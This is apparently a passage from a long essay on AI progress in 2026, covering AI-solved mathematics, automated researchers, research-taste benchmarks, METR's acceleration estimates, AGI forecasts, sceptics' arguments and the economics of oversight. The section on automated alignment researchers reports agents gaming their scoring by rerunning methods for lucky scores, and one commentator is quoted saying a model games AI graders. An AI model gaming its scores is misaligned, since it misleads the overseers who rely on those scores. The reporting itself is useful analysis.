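Even with a checker that catches 99% of mistakes, someone who picked one of the passed attempts would be wrong ten times out of eleven. Making 100,000 attempts wouldn't help, because the wrong ones would increase in proportion to the right ones. Training the model on the passed attempts would make matters worse, since most of them would be wrong. Adding a second checker with the same error rate would cut the share of mistakes that pass to 1 in 10,000, but only if the two checkers' errors were unrelated, and two LLMs trained on similar text may well pass the same bad argument.

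Even a perfect proof checker tests only the statement someone gives it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an Erdős problem about "density", a word with several definitions in mathematics. An AI system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. The proof checker Lean could confirm both results but couldn't determine which definition Erdős meant. Implicit context therefore matters in mathematics too, though a mathematician can often specify the intended meaning once, before the search begins.

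### The mathematics of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time. The proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's staff set AI agents to work on several famous problems at once. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so nobody had to guess the answer. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution, and used another AI tool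 to pool each group's most useful ideas. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone. If those tokens were ordinary English, reading them at 250 words a minute without stopping would take roughly 740 years.

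The 10,000 agents worked more like a community of researchers than a single mathematician, sending one another 2.7 million messages and building on partial results. People chose the problem and redirected the effort halfway through. In August, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had solved a version of the problem without viscosity, with much help from LLMs. Scientific American traces their approach to two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies having seen their work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute affects who deserves credit, but it does little to support the claim that machines can't outperform people at mathematics, since the agents still had to find a proof that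 nobody had published.

Results on standard tests improved just as fast. Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of problems that can take specialists weeks to solve and whose answers a program can check. GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, solved 13% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The best models now solve nearly all of the problems, so their scores no longer distinguish them.

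OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives no sign that this access raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score. The model did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see (55%) than on those it could (25%), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A revision in June corrected 12 problems and removed 7, about two in five of the original set, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

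We can't tell from a famous solution how often the same system fails. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not," and they designed their own test to fix this. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and would each merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

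Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, brought the total to five. The chance of success per attempt, p, varied widely between problems. The model settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the others without settling any, so its average chance on those was probably below 2% per attempt. It could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 attempts at a problem would very probably succeed, but at $300 each they would cost $3 million. Some problems that the model fails to solve in a small test may therefore be solvable with more spending.

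In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it succeeded on about 9% if partial progress counts. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). About 45% of the papers come with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). Finding the mistakes in the other 400 or so is left to readers and will take them a lot of work.

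The cost can also be very low. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, although that figure covers only the problems in the announcement.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a protest. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, September 2026) says that AI companies are harming mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. It describes solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

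This doesn't deny that AI can outperform people. The medallists accept that it can now solve major problems, and their complaint would be unconvincing if it couldn't. They disagree about what to measure, much as Vallor objects to judging people by how efficiently they complete tasks.

One of the Erdős problems shows the kind of understanding they fear losing. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, with a slightly smaller maximum. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number could be. He conjectured that for a set of n numbers, it must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in an attempt that cost $405. Its proof shows that sets with much smaller maximums exist, but not how many numbers they need. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in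 terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. Lean had already established that the result was true, but Bloom's version made it easier for people to see why.

Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their test measures solving problems, not finding them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key lemmas (intermediate results) should be than to prove them. A checker can't easily score whether a question is worth asking.

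If understanding means what people gain from a proof, a machine that prints a correct but unreadable proof has done only part of the job. By the medallists' argument, AI has so far mastered only part of mathematics, but that is no reason to think a machine couldn't learn to explain proofs well. Examiners can test whether students have understood an explanation, although this takes much longer than checking a proof in Lean.

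### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Research on AI itself lets us compare work that has a clear score with work that doesn't. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to make small open models less prone to ten faults, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information.

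For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model, received a score and tried again. On each benchmark the score was

fraction of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect 1. The researchers combined results from several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. Closing 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

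The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

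The people, however, couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. With that many attempts, the agents could have won even if their typical idea was worse than a typical human one. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning method look somewhat better than it is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but they think it shows that agents can find promising methods at a scale people can't match.

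The agents also relied on human work. Of their methods for addressing flattery, 98% followed a published approach. Their score on that fault fell from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature review, although this was a single run. But 30 runs that the researchers started from human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

Some agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring. Monitoring software detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. The final methods also had a side effect: they made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test was too small to rule out chance, so these drops didn't disqualify the methods.

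### Judging research before anyone has done it

Choosing which research to do is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good AI safety proposals from poor ones. An LLM wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the ratings differed by at least two points out of five.

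Guessing would match the researchers' labels 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored so close to 50% that they might have been guessing. Newer models did no better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), Sarah Wang found that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

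With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. The human figure also depends on the selection of clear cases. Before discussion and without the filters, researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time, so good judgement about proposals is evidently scarce among people too. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers rather than correctness, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

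Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured research judgement by its results instead. The model under test gets one of eight research problems and decides which experiments to run, while a separate AI agent writes the code. The model sees each result before it plans the next experiment. Sherburn compares it with the best of at least two human experts on each problem:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs for the same score

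If an expert needs 20 hours of computing where the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had scored near chance on TASTE.

The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different kinds of judgement. A model in TasteVal can abandon a bad idea after one experiment, whereas in TASTE it has to recognise the bad idea from the proposal alone. Human researchers learn what works partly by watching projects fail, often over years. Models may be poor at judging proposals mainly because nobody has yet been able to give them many thousands of proposals with reliable verdicts on how each turned out. If so, the weakness would last for some time but not necessarily forever, since companies that automate their research will collect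 such verdicts.

### From checkable tasks to other work

In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

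That failure rate is surprising, because programs are supposed to be easy to check. Running a program shows whether it works in the case someone tried. Inference software also has to be fast and stay reliable when many people use it at once, and a quick test may reveal little about either. Some tasks that look checkable can therefore be only partly checked. Longer tasks also need more help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed at least one human intervention, and that people still set the research priorities.

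High scores on tests don't always carry over to ordinary jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is only one commentator's view, but it is what one would expect from a model trained against imperfect checkers.

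An earlier Anthropic experiment measured how well methods carry over to new tasks. Nine agents looked for ways to train a model without giving it the correct answers. Anthropic scored their methods by how much they closed the gap to a model trained on correct answers, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had reached 0.97. On new tasks, their methods scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in programming, according to a summary of the experiment, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*.

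Other evidence suggests that the models have learned something more general. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC puzzles, puts a system into unfamiliar games where it has to discover how things work. A system that relied on brute force would need far more moves than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model needed as few moves as people, or fewer. The benchmark's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. The games still show a player quickly whether a move has worked, so the result is better evidence that the model can learn from feedback than that it can do without it.

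Much human work allows only one attempt. A company can't negotiate the same merger 10,000 times and keep the best result. When n is 1, the chance of at least one success is p, so a human negotiator who succeeds half the time is more likely to succeed than a machine that succeeds a third of the time. The machine could practise against simulated opponents, as robots practise in simulated kitchens, but its results would then be checked only against the simulation. Suppose the simulated buyers give in whenever a seller threatens to walk away, because they imitate film characters who often did. Out of 10,000 practice negotiations, the system will keep those with the boldest threats, and the first real buyer may respond to such a threat by ending the talks.

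## How forecasts of superintelligence account for missing human understanding

Forecasters of superintelligence have to judge how much of the work of improving AI is like writing proofs, which a machine can attempt thousands of times, and how much is like negotiating a merger. Most make this judgement indirectly. They extend past trends in AI capabilities, estimate how much AI already speeds up AI research, and work out how soon the faster research would produce machines that outperform the best people. They rarely include context, culture or feeling by name. These matter to the forecast only if AI can't take over the work that needs them, and their effect depends on how much of the work that is.

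### Trends in task length

One widely used trend is the length of the tasks that models can complete. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains how METR, where she works, measures it. METR rates a software task by the time a human expert would need for it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. If horizons double every d months, a horizon of H₀ hours grows in t months to

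H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. If it doubled every seven months, as METR had earlier estimated, it would reach about 16 hours a year later (5 × 2^(12/7)). Cotra suspected that the trend had sped up, so she guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. Within two months METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

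*METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because models that reason in writing improved two to three times as fast as other models.

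The trend would look doubtful if horizons stopped growing for a year or so while spending on computing kept rising. So far, forecasts based on the older, slower trend have turned out too low. But tasks in a test like this have to include everything a stranger needs to do them, so the trend describes work whose implicit context someone has already supplied. A model's horizon could reach a month on such tasks and still be much shorter on an office project that depends on what two managers agreed over lunch.

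### The work left to people

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much the remaining work matters. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, so f is 0.8 and k is 10. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 don't change, and the project takes 28 days. The speed-up is 100/28, or about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

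| Share of work sped up (f) | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

During the other 20 days, people would draw on the understanding that critics say AI lacks. They might spend that time choosing a question worth the effort, finding out why a colleague dropped the same idea last year, or persuading a manager to release some computing time. TASTE suggests that some of this is still hard for AI. The best model it tested was only ten points above guessing at telling good research proposals from poor ones.

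A forecaster and a critic can agree on the formula but disagree about f. A critic who thinks machines can never get the context they need will expect f to stop rising, perhaps at 0.8, while a forecaster who expects superintelligence soon will expect it to keep rising. Small gains near 1 make a big difference, since raising f from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the ceiling from 20 to 100.

The formula also assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. Researchers can change the mix, for example by running a hundred small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The human part of the work can also grow, as it did in the firms where reviewing AI-written code became the bottleneck.

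Anthropic's own figures show how hard it is to infer a speed-up from output. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that some colleagues at METR dispute, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Commenters on Kwa's post discussed a strict bottleneck, in which each line of code still needs as much non-coding work as before. If researchers used to spend half their time on that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the extra code is worth less. For instance, a team might use the extra code to test many more product ideas without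 finding good ones any more often.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives outsiders a rare look at how fast an AI company's research is moving. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed data on staffing, computing and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

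The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before it

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

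METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose how much its conclusions depended on what was removed. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redactions cover the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a critic of AI would most want to examine. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR said that much of the redacted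 evidence could be read in more than one way.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could draw a weaker conclusion, that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders will be able to test METR's estimate against future releases. If Anthropic's scores return to their old rate of growth while its staff use AI more than ever, METR was wrong about the size of the acceleration or its cause.

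Earlier expectations had been too low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's public statements were also cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", but privately called it plausible that it was already greater than 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

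### From faster progress to faster researchers

METR's figure measures progress on tasks with clear answers, so it provides little direct evidence about work that depends on unstated context. But research at Anthropic includes much work of this kind, and a doubling of the company's overall pace may imply that AI has taken over a large part of it. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

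A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently that power is used. Researchers can improve only the efficiency. Suppose computing power and efficiency gains each used to contribute half of all progress. If progress has doubled from 1 to 2 while computing power still contributes 0.5, efficiency gains must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. Cotra estimates this multiple at two to three.

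Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing grows as before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of two to three times the rate therefore requires four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI would have to help as much as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues per researcher.

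By Amdahl's law, AI can make research ten times faster only if it can speed up at least 90% of the work, however fast the AI is. If Cotra's estimate is right, everything AI still can't help with, including tacit knowledge and office politics, takes up at most a tenth of what used to be a researcher's work.

That would seriously weaken the critics' case, but the estimate depends heavily on its starting point. If we replace 2 with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same steps require better methods to supply 0.9 instead of 0.5. That is 1.8 times as much, and requires about 3.2 times the labour. An f of 0.7 would allow that. Cotra notes that her answer matches Anthropic staff's informal reports of a twelvefold speed-up, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

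### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it in April, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

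The group at first relied on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method had huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer measuring how much AI speeds up software engineers, and extending the growth of

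speed-up − 1

which is zero when AI makes no difference. Say engineers work twice as fast with AI today and this quantity doubles every six months. They would work 3 times as fast in six months, 5 times in a year and 9 times in eighteen months. By Amdahl's law, this can continue only if the share of work that AI speeds up keeps growing. The method therefore assumes that the part reserved for people keeps shrinking, which is what the critics deny, and the calculation gives no independent reason to believe it.

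In November 2026 the group moved its dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best ones without AI. All the authors think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The second milestone is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and the update gives it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which also requires the AI to be better by a wide margin.

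Their biggest single source was METR's assessment, from which they estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been. They then tried several ways of projecting the first milestone:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that Anthropic staff report | Mid-2028 |
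| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out the further speed-up that automation would bring, so they could easily give dates that are too late. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears because they draw heavily on data from one company, some of it reported by its own staff. The full model also has a poor recent record. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer. They acknowledge this and have not settled on an explanation. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence is a sensible fix, but it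 doesn't show that the model will predict the next year any better.

Human understanding enters the forecasting model through research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate. The model assumes that taste, like other abilities, improves as AI gets more capable. In the median run that matched METR's evidence, AI's research taste had reached that of a median researcher by September 2026. The TASTE results make that hard to believe, though Sherburn's experiments, in which an AI model that could see its results needed less computing than human experts, make it more plausible. The forecast will be badly off if taste depends on something that AI models don't acquire as their other abilities grow.

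The forecast for 2027 will be wrong if human researchers are still making a difference that AI alone cannot match at the end of the year, and no deliberate slowdown explains it. This may be hard to judge because the definition refers to a choice that companies may never face. A 35% to 65% chance of the second milestone is compatible with either outcome, so one result will be weak evidence of how good the forecast was.

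In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75% as more data came in. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers had slipped to late 2029 before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. The group estimates that the AI-driven acceleration METR found is five months ahead of the scenario, even though the broader set of measurements was behind it.

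The defence press has also reported dates this early. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, they won't have been proved wrong, because they say only that it may come that soon.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress have recently been more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts and Todd also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but adding up to a year to whatever they expected within six months would have produced good forecasts. However, 18 months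 is a short time, and most of the progress that could be scored was probably on things that are easy to measure, so these results are weaker evidence about milestones that depend on judgement.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case for "never"

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject these dates altogether. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue along these lines:

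1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the human nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to reproduce what it does.
3. Computers can run only mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer will have general intelligence equal to a person's.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex, rather than just complicated, when its parts keep changing one another, new kinds of behaviour appear, and the outcome depends on surroundings and history. Astronomers, by contrast, can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the planets are few and the laws governing their motion stay the same. One of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples of a complex system is conversation, where a joke about a colleague's cooking means something different once his chilli has made the office ill. A model fitted to old conversations relies on new ones following the same patterns,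 and they think people constantly break those patterns.

This argument goes further than Denning's, which is about knowledge that nobody can encode. They hold that even a machine with a perfect record of everything people had ever done would have learned from a process that keeps changing. The argument also identifies a real weakness, because LLMs did badly when researchers asked them how social norms had changed over twenty years, and a network whose training has ended has no information about later events unless somebody supplies it.

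The second premise is much less convincing as a limit on performance. A machine can beat a brain without reproducing it, as AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol at Go without a model of him. It doesn't need an exact model of the world either. Weather forecasters can't model the atmosphere exactly, but they give good warning of a storm three days ahead. People also have only rough models of one another, and they adjust when something surprises them. A machine that keeps receiving new information could do the same, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people adjust in some way that no machine can match.

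Landgrebe and Smith's claim has no date, so waiting cannot refute it, but some of its consequences are testable. In their 2019 paper *There is no general AI*, they argued that it is mathematically impossible for a computer to pass the Turing test because human dialogue varies too much. In the San Diego experiments where GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, judges took a later model, GPT-4.5, for the human more often than they chose the actual person when it was instructed to play a character. The conversations lasted only five minutes, and Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably ask for a longer test, but the result still weakens their argument that passing is impossible. If a machine spent months in a changing workplace and handled surprises as well as experienced colleagues did, that would be strong evidence against the rest of their case. Success in mathematics would not be, because the rules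 of proof stay the same.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the room above human performance

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. They do not say that AI will stop improving, but they deny that greater intelligence will give machines overwhelming power, partly because some tasks leave little room to outperform trained people.

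Predicting elections is one of their examples. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for one event is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A good human forecaster who says 0.6 can expect 0.22. A superintelligence could improve on the human score by only 0.01, because nearly all the error comes from chance.

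But how much is due to chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a machine reads far more local news than any person could, and can sort the races that look like 70% chances into two equal groups. If the chance is 95% in one group and 45% in the other, the machine's expected score falls to about 0.15. The ceiling is higher for a forecaster with more information, and nobody knows in advance how much useful information people are missing.

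Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear and repeated win over such teams would refute the forecasting claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, so the claim has held so far, but the gap is small. The persuasion claim is largely untested. o3 sometimes beat human persuaders in Moore and colleagues' game, but nobody in the game was persuaded to act against their own interests.

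Even if both predictions hold, they cover only some tasks. AI agents solved mathematical problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so human performance in mathematics was evidently far below the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines can far outdo people at some things, such as games where speed of calculation matters, but they would need to show that most tasks that bring power or wealth are more like predicting elections.

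Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that organisations take a long time to use new technology well. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange buildings and work designed around a central steam engine. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. Amdahl's law also implies limited gains for a whole economy. If AI did half of all work 100 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, output would only about double.

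A rapid rise in productivity across ordinary industries would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The evidence so far mostly supports it. In the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, AI made coding more productive without a matching rise in the firms' output. But hospitals and law firms must satisfy patients, clients and regulators before they change how they work, while an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most of the economy but wrong about the few companies where, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up the development of its successors.

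## How much oversight each position calls for

A hospital that schedules its nurses with AI and a company that uses AI to build better AI face different dangers, but both need oversight, meaning the ways people check, correct, limit or stop an AI system. A machine that lacks human context, culture and feeling still needs oversight, even if it seems unlikely to outwit people, because its lack of understanding can lead it to hurt them. Employers have to train forklift drivers, for example, even though a forklift understands nothing.

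The harm to expect from an AI system depends on how much it does, how often it goes wrong, how often people notice, and what a mistake costs:

expected loss = N × p × m × L

Here N is the number of actions the system takes in a year, p is the probability that an action is wrong, m is the share of wrong actions that reviewers miss, and L is the average cost of a missed one. Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent places 10,000 orders a year and an employee reviews them. The firm then buys a much better agent. Because the new one makes few mistakes, the firm lets it place bigger orders, and the employee gets used to approving them. With invented numbers:

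| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a year (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong orders (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong orders the employee misses (m) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Cost of each missed order (L) | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $20,000 | $250,000 |

The new agent makes a tenth as many mistakes but costs the firm over twelve times as much. If the firm had kept the old limit on order size, L would have stayed at $2,000 and the expected loss would have fallen to $10,000.

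People who disagree about AI tend to worry about different parts of this formula. Those who think machines will always miss context expect p to stay high. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, mostly want to lower L by helping society better withstand mistakes and attacks. Those who expect machines to exceed their overseers fear that m will approach 1.

### When people have to supply the context

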